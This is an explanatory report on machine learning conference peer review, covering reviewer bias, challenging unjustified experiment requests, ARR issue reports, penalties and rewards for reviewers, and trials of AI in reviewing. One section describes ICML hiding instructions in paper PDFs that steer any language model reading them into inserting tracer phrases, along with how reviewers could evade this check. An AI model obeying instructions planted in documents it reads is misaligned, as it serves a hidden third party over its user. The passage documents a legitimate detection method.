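The gap between 0.4% and 14.8% overstates how differently reviewers treat the two kinds of paper. Authors who work on English often don't mention the language, so reviewers have fewer chances to comment on it. The AI model also read only the title, abstract and review, so it may have missed claims elsewhere in the paper. On the passages that people had labelled, it missed biased remarks more often than it wrongly flagged unbiased ones. The data come mostly from accepted papers, so they probably leave out many of the worst reviews. Most importantly, Barkhordar and colleagues counted remarks but did not measure whether they lowered the papers' scores or chances of acceptance.

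The evidence about negative results comes from other fields. *Prior and Prejudice* cites several studies in which reviewers preferred papers that reported an effect to otherwise equal papers that found none. It also describes a 1977 experiment in which reviewers read versions of one manuscript with the same procedure but opposite results, and were significantly harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. Machine learning reviewers may react the same way to a paper showing that a popular method has no advantage, but these studies did not test that.

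The evidence that reviewers treat simple methods worse consists mainly of complaints, like those behind ACL Rolling Review's warning against the objection "too simple". These complaints show that authors feel mistreated, but not that reviewers score a simple method lower than an equally good complicated one. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, one of which has an extra component that does not affect the results.

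Small controversial fields may also be vulnerable to what John Langford, a machine learning researcher, calls torpedo reviewing. Russo (2021) repeats his warning in *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences*. If only two or three reviewers out of hundreds object to a line of research, they can bid for every paper on it and give each one a terrible review. Assigning reviewers partly at random would make this harder, though the reviews would be less expert. Langford argued that the danger was real but did not measure how often it happened.

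Russo also argues that authors now put so many results into appendices that reviewers have come to expect more of everyone. This would most hurt groups with little compute, but Russo offers no measurements for this argument either.

Comparing scores across subjects does not easily reveal a bias against one of them, because a low average may mean that reviewers in that field are strict, that they undervalue certain work or that the papers are weaker. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) warns against such comparisons in its title. At ACL 2023, papers on low-compute topics reached the main conference less often than papers on large language models, which could also be for any of these reasons.

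### Can a large experiment reveal a rich laboratory?

Even without names or a preprint, reviewers may be able to guess where a paper comes from. If it describes training a model on thousands of chips, for example, few organisations could have done the work. If reviewers then favoured the paper, as WSDM's reviewers favoured papers from top companies, hiding the names would not fully protect smaller groups. None of the studies in this section tested this hypothesis.

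Some evidence makes it plausible. Tomkins and colleagues say that nobody could anonymise work on a large, well-known computer system. They also cite a program that identified authors with 40% to 50% accuracy, and 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. But that program used the papers' citations, not their experiments, and other studies found that human reviewers often guess wrong.

The ICLR data offer little support for a large effect. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal scores, 303 papers from Google and DeepMind had almost no advantage and 92 from Microsoft had a disadvantage worth half a point. Ibrahim and colleagues found hardly any gap among papers without preprints, although their ranking covers computer science institutions, not laboratories with many chips. Both studies examined decisions on papers with equal scores, so they would miss any favour that reviewers had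 already shown in the scores.

Researchers could test this directly by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which some reviewers read a version of a paper with a large experiment and others read a version with a small one. They would use only papers without preprints and ask reviewers, after scoring, to guess which institution the paper came from. If reviewers named wealthy laboratories no more often after reading the large version, the hypothesis would fail. If they named them more often and also gave that version higher scores, the cause could be the guess, the larger experiment or both. The researchers could separate these effects by telling some readers of each version, truthfully, that the authors work at a small university.

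The answer would affect how conferences collect information about compute. ACL's 2023 checklist encouraged authors to report their compute budget in the paper, which may help reviewers guess who did the work. CVPR avoids this risk by collecting hardware information on a separate form.

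## Who should challenge a bad review?

The other reviewers of a paper are in the best position to challenge an unjustified request, because they have read the paper and have little to lose. The area chair has to settle the dispute, and authors need a way to report the problem if nobody else objects. But fellow reviewers often stay silent, and area chairs seem to judge a criticism more by how many reviewers made it than by whether it is correct.

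### Is there a duty to speak up?

No conference gives a complete argument that researchers should police one another's reviews. The argument below is a reconstruction that takes most of its premises from what conferences tell reviewers.

The first premise is that reviewers have power over authors. ACL Rolling Review reminds reviewers that anonymity puts them "in a position of power" and that it is easier to be dismissive in writing than face to face. ARR's aim is to discourage sarcasm, but the same imbalance exists when a reviewer asks for an experiment. A one-sentence request can require 8,000 GPU-hours from authors who never learn who made it, and the reviewer loses nothing if the experiment turns out to be pointless.

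Authors cannot safely press a complaint themselves, because they need the same reviewer to raise a score and anything they say in their own favour looks self-interested. ACL Rolling Review advises them not to press reviewers for higher scores and warns that repeated reminders to a silent reviewer will probably annoy the area chair. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 area chairs. One said that authors are polite to reviewers but "mean" when they write to the area chair, because they want to discredit the reviewer. An area chair who has seen this often may also discount an honest complaint.

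Everyone who submits papers benefits from other people's reviewing. NeurIPS based its 2025 rules for reviewers on this "shared commitment", and ARR points out that authors and reviewers are the same people. It seems to follow that researchers who rely on fair reviews should help keep them fair. Reviewers already contribute by writing reviews, which is a good reason not to expect them to search for bad reviews of other papers. It is a weaker excuse for ignoring a bad review of a paper they have just read, since a comment takes only a few minutes.

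Finally, an unchallenged demand can become a norm. ARR warns that as rude or dismissive reviews increase in number, they become more normal, and each reviewer becomes more likely to receive one. ARR does not say this about requests for costly experiments, but it plausibly applies to them too. New reviewers learn what to ask for partly from the reviews they receive. Authors who expect reviewers to want a larger model will run one in advance if they can, and reviewers then get used to seeing it. Nobody has measured whether requests spread in this way.

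If these premises hold, the duty falls on anyone who sees an unjustified request, can judge it and can object without much sacrifice. It does not apply to fair requests, where the paper's claim depends on the experiment and no cheaper one would test it.

### What each person can do

**Fellow reviewers** can question the request in the discussion. At ARR, this is part of their job, because the discussion is meant to catch mistakes, misunderstandings and breaches of the guidelines. Reviewers there do not know one another's names, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, so a student can contradict a professor without fear. In the optimiser example, a second reviewer could point out that the paper's narrower claim does not depend on a test at 7 billion parameters.

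Without such a comment, the area chair can't tell whether the other reviewers agree with the request or just didn't notice it. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined how area chairs treated criticisms of 298 accepted papers from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. An AI model split the reviews into separate issues and looked for each one in the area chair's decision note.

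| Reviewers who raised the issue | Issues | Share that reached the area chair's note |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

Area chairs could have good reason to give more weight to issues that several reviewers raise, since serious problems are more likely to catch the attention of more than one. But when the model checked the criticisms of 101 papers against the text, it found that area chairs were no more likely to repeat correct criticisms than incorrect ones. They repeated about 5% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised, whether the paper confirmed or refuted them. A reviewer who repeats a colleague's request without checking it may therefore give it much more weight than it deserves.

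The check may have marked some correct criticisms as refuted, because the model read the final version of each paper, to which the authors may have added an experiment after a reviewer asked for it. About 89% of the criticisms marked as refuted were complaints that something was missing, the kind most exposed to this error. The evidence that area chairs ignore correctness is therefore suggestive at best.

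Fellow reviewers often don't join the discussion. Rogers and colleagues report that area chairs at ACL 2023 opened discussions on 2,901 papers, and no reviewer replied on 794 of them. They also describe a strong paper that the conference rejected despite one expert reviewer's support. The reviewer was surprised by the decision but had not joined the discussion, believing a positive review was enough.

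**Area chairs** have the most power over an individual request. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* ask them to look for vague complaints, such as "too few experiments" without specifying what is missing, and to have the reviewer fix them, ideally before the authors see the review. Area chairs can also ask reviewers which revisions would raise their scores, and leave the rest out of the meta-review. In rare cases of serious malpractice, they can announce that they will disregard a review.

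Not all area chairs are comfortable using this power. Arous and colleagues found that some read the papers and argued for promising ones, while others stayed neutral and followed the reviewers' consensus. Five of the 27 area chairs interviewed said they worried about whether they should overrule reviewers. Eighteen gave more weight to long, detailed reviews that offered concrete evidence and came from reviewers who took part in the discussion. That is usually sensible, although Goldberg and colleagues showed that padding alone can raise a review's rating. The interviews date from 2023, and only about 5% of the area chairs the researchers contacted took part, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each habit is.

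**Authors** can explain in the rebuttal why their claim doesn't need the experiment, offer a less demanding one or narrow the claim. If that fails, they can report the review where the conference allows it. Rogers and colleagues argue that authors are the only people with an incentive to read the reviewing guidelines and enforce them. Authors also know their experiments better than anyone. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a collection of reviews for testing AI reviewers, shows that conflicts between authors and reviewers are mostly about experiments, methods and comparisons.

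At ARR, authors can also resubmit the paper and ask for different reviewers. ARR recommends this when a reviewer has strong objections that the authors consider unfair. Resubmitting is safer than disputing the review, but it delays the paper, and the reviewer never finds out that the request was unreasonable.

**Program chairs** cannot read every review (ACL 2023 had 12,606), but they can write a clear rule about extra experiments, tell area chairs what to do when a reviewer breaks it, and check that the area chairs do it. They can also ban requests for new experiments outright, as CoRL did. They decide on penalties too, although ACL Rolling Review, in *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), reserves these for conduct such as missing deadlines without warning or writing extremely terse reviews.

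### How to report a review at ARR

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) introduced review issue reports in October 2024, according to its *ARR Changelog*. They developed from the system at ACL 2023, where authors had to type their complaints into a plain-text template. Under the 2026 guidelines, the process works as follows.

1. **The authors reply to the review.** They have up to 5,000 characters per review and may cite the reviewer guidelines. They can include a small new experiment if it directly answers a reviewer's question.
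2. **The reviewer has a last chance to revise.** After the discussion with the authors ends, reviewers get a short period to finish updating their reviews.
3. **The authors file the report.** They open a form attached to the review, select one or more of twelve issue types and justify each choice.
4. **The area chair judges the report.** In the meta-review, the area chair ticks a box to confirm having taken the issue into account, or another to say that the complaint was not justified. If the authors reported several issues, both boxes may apply. A written reply is optional.
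5. **The senior area chairs see the report.** They read it with the reviews when they decide whether to accept the paper. A report does not make the reviewer revise the review or change a score.

Since December 2024, authors have had a second form for reporting the meta-review to the senior area chairs if the area chair mishandles the case. ARR warns them not to use it to argue over a reasonable difference of opinion.

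The issue types are coded I1 to I12. ARR has put most of these codes next to the matching passages in the reviewer guidelines so that authors can search for the rule they think the reviewer broke.

| Code | What the matching guideline asks of reviewers |
|---|---|
| I1 | Be specific about any problem |
| I2 | Check the review against the list of common objections |
| I3 | Justify the soundness score in the text |
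| I4 | Keep a professional and neutral tone |
| I6, I7 | Adjust expectations to the kind of paper |
| I10 | Justify requests for extra experiments or comparisons with closed models |
| I11 | Update the review after the authors' response |

The other four codes (I5, I8, I9 and I12) have no matching passage in the reviewer guidelines.

Suppose the authors of the optimiser paper limit their claim to models of about 150 million parameters. A reviewer gives the paper a low soundness score and lists the lack of a test at 7 billion parameters as a reason to reject it. The authors explain the limit in their response, but the reviewer doesn't change the review. Their report might read:

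> **I10: unjustified request for an extra experiment.** The reviewer gives "no results at 7 billion parameters" as a reason to reject. In our title and abstract, we claim a speed-up only at about 150 million parameters, and the reviewer does not say which claim the larger experiment would test. Under H13, the request should therefore be listed as a suggestion. The reviewer's question about the baseline was fair, and we have answered it with a search over 16 settings.

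The report does not mention that the experiment would take twelve weeks on the group's four GPUs. Under H13, the complaint's validity depends on whether the claim needs the experiment, so it would be just as valid from a laboratory with 400 GPUs. The authors also concede that one of the questions is fair, which makes it easier for the area chair to believe them about the other. If the missing experiment is the only reason for the low soundness score, they could add I3.

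An area chair who agrees would tick the first box and leave the experiment out of the suggested revisions. The low score would stay on record unless the reviewer changed it, but the senior area chairs would know why to discount it.

If the authors had made the claim about language models in general, their report about the review should fail. ARR tells authors to report only a lack of due diligence, and a reviewer who explains why a general claim needs a larger test has been diligent, even if the authors disagree.

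Authors can also report reviewers who make new demands of a revised paper. gucci-j (2025), an author who has been through this process, writes that some reviewers ignore the rule against raising new issues at that stage, and recommends reporting them.

### How often do authors complain?

At ACL 2023, authors flagged 12.9% of all reviews. Rogers and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because about 100 papers left the process before the final decisions, some perhaps because of bad reviews. If every review of those papers had been faulty, the share would rise to 15.3%. Complaints about lazy thinking were the most frequent, followed by complaints that the reviewer seemed to lack expertise (4.3% of reviews) and that the scores did not match the text (3.6%). Authors could not yet flag a request for an unjustified experiment separately, as they now can with I10.

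Nobody has published how often area chairs uphold complaints. The closest figure comes from ACL 2023, where area chairs reported addressing flagged issues in at least 30.59% of submissions, but addressing a complaint can also mean rejecting it. Rogers and colleagues do not say whether the figure is a share of all submissions or only of those with a flagged review, though the second reading fits their conclusions better. Authors flagged 1,620 reviews, so at most 40% of the reviewed papers had a flagged review. If area chairs had addressed flags in 31% of all papers, they would have handled most of the complaints, yet Rogers and colleagues say that many were not properly addressed. They add that some area chairs may have considered a complaint without recording it because the interface was clumsy.

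About 82% of the authors who answered ACL's exit survey rated the system's usefulness at 3 or 4 out of 4, though only 556 authors responded.

The complaints were spread about as widely as if the 1,620 flags had been distributed at random among the conference's 4,490 reviewers.

| Flagged reviews per reviewer | Reviewers at ACL 2023 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,060 | about 1,130 |
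| Two | 201 | about 200 |
| Three or more | 50 | about 27 |

The last row is the only sign of repeat offenders, and some of those reviewers may simply have written more reviews. Removing the 50 worst reviewers would have left about nine in ten of the flagged reviews. Bad reviews appear to be occasional lapses by many people, which is a good reason to ask everyone in a discussion to watch for them.

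ARR has collected reports since 2024 but has not released figures on them. In July 2026, the ACL Rolling Review Data Collection, a project that prepares review data for research, announced that a new licence would allow it to share the issues that authors report. Those data could show how many I10 reports authors file, but they will cover only people who consent, and a reviewer who has just been reported may be less willing to consent.

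### Objections to policing reviews

Area chairs already have too much to do. ARR received 17,087 submissions in May 2026 and had 1,424 qualified area chairs, according to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*. That is twelve papers per area chair, the most that ARR's guidelines allow for. Twelve papers have at least 36 reviews, so if authors complained about reviews as often as they did at ACL 2023, each area chair would judge four or five complaints. At fifteen minutes per complaint, this would take a little over an hour. Some of the area chairs in the interviews spent only about ten minutes on a paper, or two hours on twelve, so the complaints would increase their work by more than half.

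A good report saves the area chair some work because it points to one sentence in the review and one rule. Fellow reviewers could save more by settling the point in the discussion, but area chairs probably can't rely on them. Of the 27 area chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed, 22 said reviewers often disengaged after submitting their reviews. ARR reviewers were also busy in May 2026, averaging almost five reviews each.

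A second worry is that authors will complain about fair criticism, and they clearly do sometimes. At ACL 2023, 95% of the flagged reviews had a score of 3 or less for soundness or excitement, compared with about 72% of the reviews that nobody flagged. Comments from area chairs also suggested that many complaints were not fully justified. But a low score doesn't prove that a complaint is unfair, since an unjustified demand for experiments will often come with a low score.

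Rogers and colleagues were surprised that active reviewers drew more complaints. The odds of a complaint were about 1.4 times as high for reviewers who had posted in the discussion or edited their review more than once, after adjusting for scores and other factors. Area chairs saw the complaints before they opened the discussion, so some reviewers may have become active because an area chair asked them about a complaint.

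Complaints on social media are an even poorer guide to which reviews are bad. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) found that people who post about a rejection tend to have unusually high scores. On Reddit, the rejected ICLR 2025 papers that authors posted about had a higher average score (6.53) than the accepted ones (6.45). The paper attributes this to authors who post mainly to protest a decision. A reporting form at least makes authors name a rule and give reasons, and lets organisers compare the number of complaints with the number of reviews.

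The most serious risk is that reviewers who fear complaints will hold back honest criticism. Something similar happened during the discussion period for ICLR's 2026 conference, when somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR (2026) received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt under pressure to change their scores. Those reviewers' names had been exposed, whereas when authors report a review at ARR, the report goes to an area chair and the authors still don't learn the reviewer's name.

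The area chair knows the reviewer's name, and six of the area chairs interviewed suggested tracking reviewers' reliability to help choose future reviewers. If organisers counted every complaint, including unjustified ones, reviewers could protect themselves by giving high scores. Counting only complaints that an area chair has upheld would reduce that temptation, provided area chairs judge them carefully.

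No study has tested whether ARR's reports have made reviewers less willing to point out real faults, such as a badly tuned baseline. A fall in the total number of criticisms would not be enough to show this, because reviewers are supposed to drop unjustified requests. Researchers could ask experts to list the faults in a sample of papers from before and after October 2024, then count how many of those faults the reviewers had mentioned.

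## Do penalties, rewards and automated checks improve reviewing?

Penalties and automated checks change what some reviewers do, but there is little evidence that they make reviews better. A ban on AI tools at ICML 2026 reduced their use without noticeably changing decisions. Automated feedback at ICLR 2025 led some reviewers to be more specific, though nobody checked whether their criticisms became more accurate. None of the penalties targets reviewers who ask for unaffordable experiments.

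### Penalties from CVPR 2025 to CVPR 2026

Until 2025, most machine learning conferences had no penalty for careless reviewing. CVPR introduced one that year. Area chairs could flag a review as "highly irresponsible", and the program chairs could then reject every paper by that reviewer. CVPR also began requiring all qualified authors to review. In 2024 it had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors, and it considered it unfair that so many authors did not contribute.

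To punish reviewers, CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review. Zhong (2026), who argues for a system of reviewer credits in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, says that CVPR mostly punished people who had abandoned their reviews, a breach that is easy to prove. The penalty makes no difference to reviewers whose papers would have been rejected anyway. If the punished reviewers' papers were of average quality and CVPR accepted about a quarter of submissions, as it did in 2026, those reviewers had submitted about 75 papers, of which about 56 would have been rejected without the penalty.

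NeurIPS was more cautious in 2025 and penalized late reviewers only by delaying their access to the reviews of their own papers. If an area chair flagged a review, the reviewer could first fix it, and the program chairs could reject the reviewer's papers for gross negligence only if serious problems remained. NeurIPS confirmed 11 cases of gross negligence that year among more than 20,000 reviewers.

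At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), reviewers and area chairs whom the program chairs find highly irresponsible cannot submit papers in the next cycle or commit reviewed ones to a conference. This rule took effect in May 2025, in time for EMNLP. Under EMNLP's *Criteria for Determining Irresponsible Reviewers*, reviewers who missed the deadline were automatically flagged unless they had declared a personal emergency beforehand. CSPaper, a discussion site for computer scientists, cites the chairs' decision letter in reporting that EMNLP rejected 82 papers, about 1% of submissions, over irresponsible reviewing. Under ARR's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025), late reviewers would also lose access to the reviews of their own papers.

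In 2026, CVPR ended an unofficial grace period for late reviews and planned to warn co-authors by email that a missing review could get their paper rejected. Reviewers who used a language model risked a two-year ban on submitting, according to CVPR's training material. CVPR also planned to share statistics on each reviewer's quality and punctuality with the chairs of related conferences.

| Conference | What counts as misconduct | Heaviest penalty |
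|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Missing, one-sentence, irrelevant or AI-written reviews; reviews that miss much of the paper | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Gross negligence, such as a placeholder review that the reviewer fails to fix | Rejection of the reviewer's papers |
| ARR, from May 2025 | Missing the deadline without warning; extremely terse, unprofessional or AI-written reviews | No submissions in the next cycle |
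| CVPR 2026 | Late, unreasonably short, generic or AI-assisted reviews; factual errors that reveal superficial reading | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers; two-year ban for AI use |
| ICML 2026 | Missed deadlines, poor communication, low-quality reviews, breaches of the rules on AI | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers |

The number of rejections doesn't show whether the threat worked. NeurIPS may have found only 11 cases because nearly everyone followed the rule, or because area chairs rarely reported anyone. Conferences could learn more by comparing the share of late and very short reviews before and after they introduced a penalty. That would still measure only compliance, since a reviewer can submit a long review on time and be wrong about the paper.

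### Could a reviewer be punished for a costly request?

None of the five definitions mentions requests for experiments. The closest is CVPR's 2026 rule against reviews that contain only generic comments. It could apply to a reviewer who writes little more than "needs more experiments" in every review, but not to a detailed request. The "low-quality reviews" in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* could include unjustified requests, but ICML doesn't explain the term there.

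CVPR's 2026 training material repeats the conference's rule against demanding substantial new experiments in the rebuttal. It also warns reviewers against "policy entrepreneurism", which means inventing requirements, such as that a method must beat the state of the art on every benchmark. But neither fault is on CVPR's list of irresponsible conduct.

Chairs at ACL Rolling Review (ARR) may use authors' issue reports to look for egregious cases, but ARR's examples of such cases don't include unjustified requests. A reviewer reported for making an unjustified request is therefore unlikely to face a ban.

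This caution is reasonable, because even the experts who labelled lazy thinking for Purkayastha and colleagues often disagreed, and a reviewer who could lose several papers over a disputed request might stop making fair ones. But penalties for short and generic reviews may encourage requests for costly experiments, since a reviewer who fears looking careless can make a review longer and more specific by listing experiments. No conference has tested whether penalties have this effect.

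### How ICML caught reviewers who used AI

The largest known round of penalties was for breaking a rule on AI use. ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using large language models. Others could use a model to understand the paper and related work or to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or suggest questions for the authors. The conference did not apply the ban to anyone who had insisted on using AI.

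In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how ICML enforced the ban. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form would usually include both phrases without knowing it. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was only mentioning them.

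ICML found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the reviews, which left some area chairs looking for replacements. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the penalties were for breaking a promise to follow the ban and were not a judgment of the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

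The method rarely flags an innocent reviewer. ICML estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all reviews written under the ban. But the method misses anyone who rewrites the model's text or removes the hidden instructions, and reviewers could have known about it for almost the entire review period. It caught 506 people, fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who had been under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded people ICML had already caught (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, most often asking a model for feedback, questions or edge cases. They commonly blamed their workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. Only about 7% of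 reviewers and chairs answered the survey, and people may under-report breaches, so the true rates could be quite different.

### Did the ban change the reviews?

ICML ran an experiment with its two rules. Authors had accepted review under either rule for 16,877 papers. The organisers chose 1,686 of these papers at random and gave them only reviewers under the ban. The rest could have reviewers under either rule.

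| | All reviewers under the ban | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

With samples of this size, chance alone could make the acceptance rates differ by about two percentage points in either direction, so the experiment rules out a large average effect on decisions but not a small one. It also does not show that the same papers would have been accepted under both rules, because gains for some papers could have offset losses for others.

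In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned individual reviewers to one of the two rules. On 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the scores were again almost identical. Reviewers allowed to use AI wrote reviews that were about 5.5% longer, compared with about 7% in the first experiment.

In the first experiment, area chairs rated reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, when reviewers could use AI. Adjusting for review length halved this difference, and the second comparison found no difference. Area chairs may have preferred longer reviews, as evaluators did when Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with useless text. Nobody checked whether the criticisms were correct or the requested experiments necessary.

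The ban affected behaviour. In a sample of reviews, an AI-text detector classified 48.2% of those by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those by people allowed limited AI use. Many reviewers in both groups apparently still used AI, so the experiment measured the effect of the rules, not of AI itself. If the detector is right, the ban changed how only about one review in eight was written, so the average effect of AI use on a review could be about eight times the effect of the rule. The survey suggests a much larger change in behaviour, which would make the two effects closer in size.

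Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences may do better with clear guidance and good incentives than with strict rules they cannot enforce. That is reasonable for minor uses of AI, such as polishing text, which neither organisers nor authors can easily detect. It is a weaker argument against punishing a reviewer who agrees not to use AI and then pastes in an entire machine-written review. A ban can also serve purposes the experiment did not measure, such as keeping unpublished papers confidential.

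### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

ICLR tried to help reviewers instead of punishing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that read newly submitted reviews and privately sent the reviewers suggestions. These addressed vague or unjustified comments, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and authors and area chairs never saw them.

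The system used five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two read the paper and the review, and each drafted suggestions. A third merged the drafts, a fourth removed errors and petty remarks, and the fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked unsuitable feedback, such as suggestions that only repeated the reviewer's words. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

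The organisers divided the papers at random into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Of the 22,467 eligible reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and most of the others didn't need it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Even if they revised none of the eligible reviews without feedback, the rate for all eligible reviews would be 22%, so the feedback clearly prompted revisions.

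There is some evidence that these revisions were improvements. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, reviewers overall adopted fewer than one in five suggestions, and Thakkar and colleagues had selected reviews where most were adopted. They also didn't compare these revisions with ones that reviewers had made without feedback. Reviewers who revised after feedback also added 80 words on average, and longer reviews tend to look better. This is good evidence that the system can make a review clearer when the reviewer cooperates, but not that it made the average ICLR review more accurate.

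ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, though the trial can't rule out an increase of about three percentage points. Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals to eligible reviews. Thakkar and colleagues see this as greater engagement, but it may also mean that authors had more work.

When reviewers are more specific, authors don't have to guess which experiments to run, but the reviewers may also ask for new ones. If a reviewer writes only that the experiments are unconvincing, the authors may waste compute on the wrong test. But in one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed to results in the paper for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a different dataset, which would require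 another experiment.

The designers instructed the system to leave comments alone if they were specific and actionable. The system did not assess how much compute an experiment would need, so a clear request for 50,000 GPU-hours would probably have drawn no feedback. A future version could prompt the reviewer to explain which claim depends on the experiment and whether a smaller one would test it. Current language models are much more capable than the 2024 model in the trial, but a conference would still have to test whether reviewers act on such feedback.

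### Awards for good reviewers

Conferences also offer rewards. In 2025 CVPR added an "Outstanding Reviewer" sign to the posters of people who had reviewed well. It also raised the share of reviewers given this award from 2% to 6%, according to Voxel51's *Opening remarks from CVPR 2025*. ARR lists its best reviewers publicly and offers some of them free virtual attendance at a conference. In 2026 ICML gave a quarter of its reviewers a Gold award and free registration, and gave another quarter a Silver award.

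There is no good evidence that these awards improve reviews. In the ICML survey, Gold reviewers who had used AI were more likely to say they had checked its output extremely carefully. But careful reviewers are more likely to win an award, so this doesn't show that the prospect of an award made anyone more careful. Zhong cites a 2015 analysis by Gasparyan and colleagues, mainly about medical journals, which concluded that no incentive for reviewers had proved effective on its own.

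An award can also encourage the wrong behaviour if the people choosing winners misjudge quality. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters in a paper's average review length was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, on the same −2.5 to 2.5 scale. If area chairs nominate reviewers by the same standard, awards may encourage long lists of requests.

### A proposal for reviewer credits

Zhong wants to replace separate prizes with a currency called OpenReview Points, which researchers would earn by reviewing and could spend at any participating conference. The following values are only Zhong's illustrations.

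| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a standard review | Earn 1 |
| Help with an emergency review | Earn 2 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | Earn 3 more |
| Opt out of an assigned review duty | Pay 5 |
| Exempt a co-author from reviewing | Pay 10 |
| Request another expert reviewer for a disputed paper | Pay 50 |
| Get free registration | Pay 100 |

At these rates, somebody who writes 15 standard reviews a year would need more than three years to earn an extra expert and almost seven to earn a free registration. An extra expert could help a small group whose paper is in trouble over one unreasonable request, but a newcomer would have to wait a long time for one. Zhong proposes giving new researchers some initial points and softer penalties.

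Authors might also deposit perhaps 10 points with each submission. They would get the points back if the conference accepted the paper or judged it a fair attempt. Zhong argues that this is workable because reviewers agree most about clear rejections, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. The deposit would discourage unfinished submissions without the need for a fee, which would exclude poorer researchers.

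Points also allow smaller penalties than rejecting a reviewer's own papers. If authors reported a bad review, and the other reviewers and the area chair agreed, the reviewer could receive a warning or lose some points. Zhong wants to discourage thoughtless demands for "more experiments", which are too minor to justify rejection. This makes the proposal better suited to unjustified requests than any existing penalty. However, it depends on fellow reviewers, who often don't take part in discussions, so Zhong would offer them points for doing so.

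People might try to game the system, for example by writing many poor reviews to collect points. Zhong proposes limiting how many reviews count, requiring more points for repeated purchases, and banning people from selling points or giving them away. Organisers would have to keep adjusting these rules, and area chairs would have more disputes to settle.

Zhong acknowledges that the proposal has no experimental support and needs several major conferences to cooperate to reach its full potential. The proposal also doesn't address why researchers submit so many papers. Zhong is too pessimistic in arguing that nobody can rewind history to compare different conference rules, since ICML and ICLR both ran randomised trials within a single conference. A conference could offer points to half its reviewers, chosen at random, and have experts check the accuracy of both groups' reviews. Zhong does recommend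 starting small, with benefits that conferences already offer and one-off tests of new ones.

### Who pays for a bad review?

When a conference rejects a paper because of one author's reviewing, it punishes the co-authors too. Suppose a student writes a paper with five co-authors, and each of the six has a 1% chance of breaking a reviewing rule. The paper then has an almost 6% chance of being rejected for reasons unrelated to its content.

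ACL Rolling Review (ARR) justifies its penalties by treating reviewing as part of authorship. It expects anyone who joins a paper to set aside time for reviewing, and asks co-authors to make sure their team's reviews are on time and follow the guidelines. This is a fairly good argument for penalizing missing reviews, because co-authors can remind one another about a deadline. It is much weaker for poor reviews, because reviewers must keep submissions confidential and their co-authors usually can't tell whether a review is fair. ICML limited the penalty by rejecting only the papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer, although its general rules allow it to reject all of an offender's papers.

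Detection errors make the harm to co-authors harder to justify. Kim and colleagues cite a test by Saha and colleagues of five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often mistook human reviews polished by AI for machine-written ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban, it would produce about 530 false accusations. ICML's hidden phrases avoid this problem but miss most breaches. Conferences that punish low-quality reviews have to rely on human judgement, which is safe enough for identifying a placeholder review but unreliable for deciding whether a reviewer's argument about experiments is too weak.

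Another objection is that people who review only to protect their own papers will do as little as they can. Zhong calls compulsory reviewing for every author "a slow-acting poison" for this reason, but has no data on how such reviewers perform. Relying on volunteers can also distribute the work unevenly. When ARR required one volunteer per submission, some large laboratories named the same senior researcher for all their papers, and so received far more reviews than they wrote. In ARR's simulation of a rule that made every qualified author available, the average load fell to about four reviews per person. A lighter load could improve reviews even if some of the new reviewers are reluctant, since reviewers who misused AI at ICML often gave overwork as an excuse.

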